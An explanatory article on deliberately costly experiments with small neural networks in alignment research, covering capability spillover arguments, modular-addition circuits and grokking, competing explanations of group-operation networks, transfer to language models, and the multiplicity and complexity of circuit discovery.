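# Deliberately impractical experiments on small models as alignment research

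## What a deliberately impractical experiment is and why anyone would run one

A *deliberately impractical experiment* uses a method that is too expensive or awkward to be worth using in a product, and researchers run it only to gain understanding. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, includes such experiments on very small neural networks. Researchers check a network on every input it can receive, list every candidate explanation of what it does, or retrain one model hundreds of thousands of times.

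The phrase "deliberately impractical experiment" describes a practice rather than a school of research. The people who run such experiments mostly classify them as interpretability, learning theory or the study of training data. Some had purposes other than alignment, such as explaining why networks work on data they have never seen. Alignment researchers are interested because they hope such experiments will help people understand neural networks without making AI more capable.

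### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by *weights*, adds up the results and passes a signal on. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares neurons to the variables of an ordinary program, which interact to produce an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error (the *loss*) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so the same procedure with a different seed gives a different network.

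A *transformer* is the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols), and its attention heads carry information from one position to another. *Frontier models* are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A *dense* network is an ordinary network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

A *toy model*, at the other end of the scale, is a small network that researchers train on an artificial task so they can study it completely. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, the way a clock adds hours modulo 12. The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the questions and tested it on all the rest, so they could measure exactly how well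 it does on unseen questions. Researchers studying a language model have to estimate this from a sample.

Much of the work on toy models belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likens to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The usual unit of explanation is the *circuit*, a set of units and connections within the network that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers work with circuits because describing what individual activations represent leaves out how the network combines them from layer to layer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), with neurons *V* and connections *E*, and defines a circuit as any subgraph that contains at least one path from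 input neurons to output neurons. A great many subgraphs meet that condition, so a researcher still has to show that a particular one carries out the behaviour.

The standard test is *ablation*, which means switching off part of the network, or fixing it at a constant value, and seeing what changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that the choice of constant matters. Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros, which can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the damage may have little to do with the part's real role. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over many inputs. This average can also be abnormal. For example, if the usual values lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real value falls. Resampling ablation uses the part's output on a different input from the same task, but it requires finding suitable pairs of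 inputs. All of these are attempts to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes, and not only what it outputs.

### Three kinds of impractical experiment

In a *training sweep*, researchers train many copies of a model while varying the seed, the data or the settings. For *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of one dataset to learn how each training image affects each prediction.

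*Full enumeration* means checking every possible case instead of a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and ran them on all 16.8 million possible sequences.

*Brute-force circuit analysis* lists every circuit that might explain a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues did this for a tiny network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and found 85 circuits that each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

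Some methods are impractical without being exhaustive. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built language models in which almost all weights are zero. This makes the circuits easier to read but wastes most of the compute. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared ordinary training with picking weights at random among those that fit the training data, which nobody would do to build a product.

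### The worry about speeding AI up

The case for valuing an unusable method starts from a worry that safety research makes AI more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare models on two axes, safety and general capability. A researcher who improves a model's safety may leave its capability unchanged or increase it too. They call such an increase a *capabilities externality*, also known as *capability spillover*. For example, training on users' preferences tends to make models smarter because users prefer smarter models. They also discuss truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and honesty. Work on accuracy advances capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

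They do not treat capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage, so the effect on safety is mixed. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and to show this by reporting how a method affects both a safety score and a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The more cautious course is to avoid advancing general capability at all. This is a form of *differential technological development*, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

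One objection is that some long-term safety problems only show up in capable systems, so safety researchers have to build such systems first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems can be studied without doing this, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and study the resulting systems later. The second point looks stronger now than it did in 2022, because the rest of the field has since built more capable systems.

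The measurement suits methods better than findings. A researcher who invents a training method can report a model's scores before and after using it, but one who counts the circuits in an XOR network has no improved model to score. Any spillover comes later, when someone else reads the result and has an idea. An impractical experiment therefore scores zero almost automatically, which is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

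Some alignment researchers also argue that a project can do harm by shortening the time left for serial research, in which each step needs concepts that only the previous step can supply. Extra people speed up this kind of work very little, whereas a field with ten times as many people can test ten times as many models in parallel. Suppose that part of the alignment problem needs ten years of serial work and that dangerous AI is eleven years away. A project that completes an enormous amount of parallel work but brings that AI two years closer makes things worse, because it leaves only nine years for the serial work. This standard is stricter than asking for a better balance between safety and capability, because a project can advance safety far more than capability and still use up time that can't be recovered.

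The strength of this argument depends on whether alignment research includes long stretches of work that must be done in sequence, which is hard to know before the problem is solved. Capability research may include them too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how limits on parallel work would matter once AI systems do the research themselves. Depending on how strict those limits are, they could slow the resulting explosion of technology or prevent it.

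### The argument in three premises

If spillover is the danger, a method that nobody can afford to use looks attractive. The argument for impractical experiments needs three premises:

1. The method is too costly to use in building or running a product.
2. Nobody can extract a cheap version of it.
3. The finding still tells us something about frontier models.

If all three hold, the experiment adds to what people know about powerful AI and gives its builders nothing to work with.

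The first premise is usually the easiest to establish, and researchers often state it themselves. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and say they need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model with comparable ability.

The second and third premises are in tension. If a finding holds in a frontier model, engineers are likely to find a commercial use for it. If it can't be separated from an exhaustive method, they can't use it, but nobody can check it on a large model either. The sparse models show this tension. Gao and colleagues list several ways to make the training more efficient, which would weaken the second premise. They also hope that sparse and dense models share recurring patterns of circuitry. If so, a series of sparse models, up to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, would suggest what to look for in frontier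 models, which would support the third premise.

More generally, the tension arises because understanding something often gives you a shorter way to deal with it. Read strictly, the second premise would rule out every experiment that succeeds. For example, once Gross and colleagues knew how their transformers picked out the largest number, they could prove a somewhat weaker guarantee of accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

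The premise seems better read more narrowly. Alignment researchers would welcome a way to verify a network using little compute. The argument would fail if a low-compute version made AI more capable, for example by bringing a large *compute multiplier*, the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed for the same performance. The premise is then a forecast about what other people will do with a result, and some researchers doubt that forecast enough to question whether anyone should publish interpretability findings at all.

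The third premise also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form, *transfer*, is that findings from small models hold, or methods developed on them work, in much larger models. The weak form treats small models as a hurdle to clear before large ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, takes this view in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks it released in January 2026. The release came amid a dispute between "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at full understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which settles for partial results. ARC argues that if researchers are ever to understand a language model with billions of weights completely, they probably first need to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred. Failure on a small network would then be informative even if nothing learned from it applied to larger models. Méloux and colleagues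 grant that the trouble they found in toy networks might disappear in large language models, but say that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

### Small, impractical and expensive

Small experiments can be very useful commercially, because research on toy models can lead to products. Zoology is a toolkit for testing language-model designs on artificial tasks, and its project description on Ecosyste.ms says such tasks have been "crucial for understanding and debugging issues before scaling up". A short forum post, *Is there a benefit in low capability AI Alignment research?*, recommends work on weak models partly because it gives more insight for the money and partly because it is close to mainstream AI research, so its results are more likely to be adopted. That likelier adoption is a risk for anyone worried about spillover.

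Another reason impractical experiments are mostly small is that exhaustive methods very quickly need more compute than is available. In the task that Gross and colleagues chose, each extra number in the sequence multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64, and they could feasibly check every input only for sequences of up to four numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits.

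"Expensive" can refer to absolute or relative cost. *Absolute cost* is the total compute a method uses, usually counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. *Relative cost* compares that compute with what a rival method needs for the same job. A method can have a low absolute cost and a high relative cost. For example, checking one of these transformers on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 140 trillion, which a modern graphics processor at full speed can do in well under a minute. But a proof that exploits the network's structure needs only about 2²⁵ FLOPs, some four million times fewer, and still guarantees an accuracy of at least about 95 per cent, compared with the true figure of 99.9 per cent.

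Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds on one processor to train each image classifier on half the data, so training all 300,000 took the equivalent of about a week on a machine with eight processors. A university can afford that, and could afford a good part of the roughly four million networks they trained in total, but a company could not afford to retrain its main product 300,000 times.

Which of two methods needs less computation can also change as networks grow. ARC compares its explanations with random sampling, the obvious way to estimate how often a network is right with little computation. For a network with 10 weights, a handful of calculations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match. For a network with 432 weights, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling.

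An experiment's absolute cost determines who can run it, while its relative cost determines whether a company has any reason to adopt the method. The first premise therefore depends on a high relative cost, which lasts only until somebody finds a better algorithm. The main questions about any particular experiment are what the researchers did exhaustively, what they found, what transferred to larger models, and who else could use it.

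## Small networks trained on modular addition

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has become a standard test case for attempts to explain a network completely. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a *logit*. Its answer is the number with the highest logit. For 100 + 50, that should be 37.

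Nobody needs a neural network to do modular addition. The task is attractive to researchers because they can look at all 1.4 million logits, covering every possible input, and compare what the network does with mathematics that people have understood for centuries.

### Grokking

Researchers took up such tasks because of a puzzle called *grokking*, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network gets its training questions right early on, does badly on unseen questions for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. In the runs by Nanda and colleagues, this happened after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network had been answering every training question correctly long before then, so it wasn't obvious what was still changing. To find out, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out how the finished network adds.

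### Adding by turning a dial

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a dial, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts 113. The network places each number *a* on a circle like this by storing two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the *frequency*, sets how far around the circle each step goes.

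The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it can't simply add angles. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The attention heads and neurons carry out these multiplications. The final layer then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

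A 12-number dial is small enough to do by hand. Take 10 + 5, which should give 3. With *k* = 1 each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 sits at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The identities give

- cosine: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0
- sine: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, the position of 3, so candidate 3 scores 1. But its neighbours 2 and 4 each score 0.866, so a little noise could make the network give a wrong answer.

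A second frequency fixes this. With *k* = 5, each step is 150 degrees, so 2 and 4 sit far from the right answer and score −0.866. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, which score 1, so the lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. This effect is called *constructive interference*, and it happens because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

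The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel.

Several kinds of evidence support this explanation. A weighted sum of five cosine waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency. Ablating any of the five frequencies makes the network noticeably worse, while ablating everything else cuts its loss by 70 per cent, as if the rest were noise. Four more networks with different seeds used the same method, but with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

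Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues watch the algorithm form. They measured how well the partly trained network performed with only those frequencies and without them. For about 1,400 epochs the network memorised its training questions. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the trigonometric algorithm, while its accuracy on unseen questions barely changed. Then *weight decay*, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply. Networks without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok, and with enough training data the delay in generalising disappeared.

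Nanda and colleagues presented this work as a way to study abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. It does not yet provide early warning of them, because their measures require knowing which frequencies the fully trained network uses, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

Two different algorithms can use the same circle, so finding the circle in a network doesn't prove which one it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and got every question right. The ordinary one used the method just described, which they called the *Clock*. The other had lost its easy way of multiplying and used a second algorithm, which they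 called the *Pizza*.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle, which falls inside it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which neurons compute easily, instead of multiplication.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-number dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The logits follow |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where the first factor approaches zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite positions. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, this formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, against 75 per cent for the Clock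 formula. The network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs of numbers. It got 33 per cent of questions right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

They then trained transformers of different widths, with attention ranging from none to full strength. Strong attention produced Clocks and weak attention produced Pizzas, with a sharp boundary between the two, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Many networks were neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for circles. Some networks had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

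These percentages show how much the results depend on choices that a researcher looking at one network might not think to vary. They can't be used to estimate how common Clocks are in ordinary transformers, because most of the sweep used weakened attention. The project used 226 days of GPU time on an addition table with 3,481 entries, which is hard to justify except by curiosity about the algorithms.

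Some of the variety in the reported algorithms may come from how researchers analyze the networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the rival accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) makes a similar point about multiplication modulo a prime. Networks trained on multiplication had looked much messier than those trained on addition, with every frequency present at once, because earlier researchers had analyzed them using frequencies suited to addition.

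Multiplication also has a circular structure. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ onward are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, before returning to 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's structure became simple again, and they found that it multiplied by adding exponents. A failure to find a clean algorithm may therefore be due more to the tool used to look for it than to the network.

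### Two explanations of the same networks

The Clock and the Pizza are algorithms used by different networks. A dispute about a related task is more troubling because researchers trained the same kind of network in the same way and reached incompatible conclusions.

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which each element has one that undoes it. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. The result can depend on which reordering comes first, so this group is harder than modular addition.

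Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve any such task by turning each element into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplying the two matrices, and scoring each candidate answer with a quantity that is highest for the correct one. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. In one network, two patterns predicted by this theory explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logits, and ablating the main matrix product ruined its performance.

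Chughtai and colleagues wanted to know whether different networks learn the same thing, since the case for studying small models partly depends on it. All the networks they examined, across seven groups and two architectures, seemed to use the matrix method. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-object task with different seeds, the networks differed in which kinds of matrices they used and how many. They concluded that the general principle carries over between networks but the particular circuits do not.

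Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but disagreed about the principle. They trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six. The reorderings form a group that contains smaller groups, each of which splits the whole group into classes called *cosets*. For example, all the reorderings that send the first object to fifth place form one coset. The five-object group contains only 156 smaller groups, so they could check every neuron against all of them. Nearly every neuron responded in almost the same way to all members of a coset. In their account, the network identifies the answer from the cosets that contain it. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case.

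Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their coset account equally well. One of their tests also seemed to favour cosets. Each neuron normally turns negative values into zero. When they made the neurons use absolute values instead, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

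In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points, and the classes depend on which matrices leave a given point in place. This also explains why networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common kind needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

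To test these explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a mathematical proof that a network gets a certain share of questions right (a later section covers the method). Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of their 100 networks. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. These proofs guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out on inspection to depart from the explanation, and the researchers claim to understand only about half the networks they trained.

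They point out that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the person writing the proof may have been too pessimistic about what the explanation leaves open. A more worrying result came when they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Tests of this kind can rule out an explanation, but passing them doesn't show that it is correct.

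These networks have one hidden layer, researchers could examine every input, and the mathematics was already in textbooks. Even so, ablations supported explanations that turned out to be incomplete, so I would not expect an explanation of a single larger network to be any more reliable. Ablation is good at showing that part of a network matters, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that involve the same part. Training with more random seeds helps with the separate problem of whether a correct explanation of one network applies to others.

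### Addition in language models

Arithmetic gives a fairly direct test of whether findings from these small networks transfer to language models, which have tens of thousands of times as many weights and also learn to add. The language models do ordinary rather than modular addition, and nobody trains them specifically for it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number on a *helix*, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 encodes the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

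To check that the models use this structure, the researchers took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the real internal state and 3.1 when they used a polynomial curve with as many terms. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two helices together, the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

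Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm. It is good evidence that the models use circles, but it doesn't settle how they compute the sum, because a toy Pizza network also ends up with the sum on a circle. The helix also did worse than a generic statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

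Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a very different conclusion, that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do the arithmetic. Many respond to simple patterns, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and each raises the logits of answers that fit. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because many of these heuristics favour it. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a heuristic, though it counted any overlap above 60 per cent as a match, which is fairly lenient.

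The accounts cover two of the same models, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The researchers probably disagree partly because they were describing different things. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a pattern that repeats every 2, and one that responds to a range of answers depends on the answer's size, so both could be reading from a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part in a more complicated mechanism.

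According to Anthropic's 2025 account, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also uses elements of both when it adds. One path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the results.

The use of circles to represent numbers has transferred from small networks to language models, and the small networks also gave researchers a specific hypothesis to test in larger models. The full algorithm has not clearly transferred, and neither have the frequencies, which vary with the random seed in small networks but follow decimal notation in language models. All the language models here date from 2024 or earlier, so none of this is direct evidence about today's frontier models.

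Some of these findings also appear in diffusion models, which are networks that produce images by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a small diffusion model that does modular addition with pictures of numbers.

### Could this work speed AI up?

Nanda has said that this is the kind of interpretability research he worries about least as a source of capability gains. It concerns toy models and puzzles about deep learning, far from the most advanced systems, which limits both its risk and its usefulness for alignment. If it did lead to better models, he expects it would do so indirectly, by contributing to a general science of deep learning that later produces useful ideas, or by drawing more people into interpretability, some of whose work then helps capabilities.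 He thinks the benefits for alignment clearly outweigh this risk, but rates them as only minor to moderate.

The opposing concern is that studying grokking could advance capabilities. Someone who understood why a network is slow to generalise might change training to make it generalise sooner.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries something close to this on a toy scale. It starts from the circular account of modular addition and tries to skip the long memorisation phase by constraining the network, either by bounding the geometry of its internal representations or by forcing it to treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. The designers could choose these constraints because they already knew what the solution looked like, but nobody has a comparable description for writing or programming. Hyena, a proposed replacement for attention in language models, may be a more practical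 link, since the paper that introduced it acknowledges this line of research.

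## Counting every circuit in networks that compute logic gates

Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. disagreed about which of two explanations fitted the same kind of network. Méloux et al. asked how many explanations would fit if you tried them all. To make this search feasible, they trained tiny networks to compute logic gates such as XOR. XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of modular addition, and has only four possible inputs.

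### Two ways to explain a network

Méloux and colleagues divide the field into two strategies. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out which algorithm it runs. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for where the network stores its intermediate results.

The standard of success in the circuit-first strategy is the *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run on its own, gives a different answer from the whole network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

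The algorithm-first strategy relies on *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which a proposed algorithm correctly predicts a network's output after a neuron's value is replaced with its value from a run on another input. For example, a network might compute XOR by working out whether at least one input is true (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answering "true" if the OR holds and the AND doesn't. Suppose the proposal is that a particular neuron stores the OR. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both normally give "false". But if the network runs on (0, 0) with that neuron set to its value from the (1, 1) run, the algorithm predicts "true", because the OR is now true and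 the AND is still false.

### 45,543 interpretations of one network

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, with 18 connections in total. There are 262,144 ways to keep some of these connections and delete the rest. Méloux and colleagues searched separately for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, interpretations of each circuit, algorithms that fit the network, and the places where each algorithm fits.

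The first search produced the 85 perfect circuits. To interpret one, a researcher has to say which logic gate each neuron computes, and this often depends on which of the neuron's output values the researcher counts as true. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. It computes OR if anything above 0.2 counts as true, and AND if the threshold is 0.6. Either choice can be valid, because the gates assigned to later neurons can compensate for it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

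In the algorithm-first searches, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms but still found 159 perfect minimal mappings. A mapping assigns each intermediate result to the neurons that hold it, and it is minimal if it has no unnecessary neurons.

In the circuit-first search, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest. The median fell when one network learned several gates, presumably because fewer units were then available to duplicate each other's computations. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

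The true totals are probably higher, because not all of these searches were exhaustive. They covered only two of the many algorithms that compute XOR, and the MNIST search left out most of the network. Higher totals would strengthen the conclusion, which requires just two explanations that pass the same test.

### Does it matter if every explanation works?

Méloux and colleagues suggest a pragmatic response to their own result: an explanation may only need to let people predict what a network will do and change its behaviour as they intend. If several explanations do both, people can use whichever is most convenient.

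This is convincing for the XOR network, where a perfect circuit is right on all four inputs and there is nothing left to predict. It is less convincing for a language model, because researchers can test an explanation on only a tiny sample of prompts. Two explanations that agree on the sample may disagree on an untested prompt, and alignment researchers most need reliable predictions for unusual prompts. Similarly, if either of two circuits is enough to produce a behaviour, someone who knows about only one may switch it off and wrongly expect the behaviour to stop.

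Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for anyone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation. They point to the inner interpretability framework, which draws on cognitive neuroscience and judges an explanation by several criteria together.

The algorithm-first strategy seems to need extra criteria most. Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first re-describe the activations with a function called an *alignment map* and then make the swap in the new description. They usually use only linear maps. A sufficiently powerful map can itself supply the computation it is supposed to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without the restriction to linear maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. They also reached 100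 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues noticed that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may be evidence of what the network has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The high scores that researchers get with linear maps therefore depend on an assumption about how networks store information that they can't check with interchange interventions.

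Another possible requirement is stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same after limited changes to the examples used to find it. This would exclude circuits that reflect accidents of the dataset. It wouldn't show that the circuit is unique, since a stable search might return the same one of many valid circuits every time.

### Why nobody can count the circuits in a large network

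GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and other components, so the number of possible subsets of these connections has nearly 10,000 digits. Finding every circuit would require a much more efficient method than checking each subset, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, the layered networks that Méloux and colleagues used and that also form part of transformers. They asked how hard it is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on a single input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and that such a method would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. If the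 circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is even harder. Counting the circuits is also intractable (#P-complete). Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting an approximate answer in any of the five senses they considered.

Adolfi and colleagues did identify a kind of circuit that a computer can find quickly. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break the circuit. You can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The rest of the circuit may include any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that when popular automated methods do well, it is because they find quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why these methods give different answers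 when researchers change the settings.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers have looked for pairs of circuits that do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model reads that Amy and Mark went to a shop and Mark gave a ring to somebody, and has to supply "Amy". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, and both get every example right. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

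Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If each connection adds a small contribution to the output, many different sets of connections will add up to almost the same total, because there are so many sets. This fits the steep rise in the number of circuits that Méloux and colleagues saw as they widened their networks.

However, the two circuits differ less in their components than in their connections. Of the attention heads and other components that either one uses, 64 per cent appear in both. The level of detail also affects how circuits compare across examples and tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components vary little between examples but also look alike for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

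Chen and colleagues also claim that no connection is indispensable. They cite a circuit with only three connections that gets 87 per cent of examples right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely reduces its accuracy. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31 per cent, and searches that excluded all three found good circuits only after the researchers separated the examples by the order of the names. The circuits therefore seem to depend on a small shared core more than the claim implies.

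It also suggests that a model may process examples of the same task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that this is common, and proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit in each group. On this view, some circuits overlap little because they are different mechanisms.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the opposite case. It extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence: after A B C D … A B C, the answer is D. The words were grouped into bands by how common they are. In the largest model, three searches within the same band agreed on only 21 to 27 per cent of connections, yet across the five models each circuit worked about as well on the examples used to find the others as on its own.

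In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal states between bands, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 per cent of the time. The circuits seem to be different selections from one copying mechanism. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that depended on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

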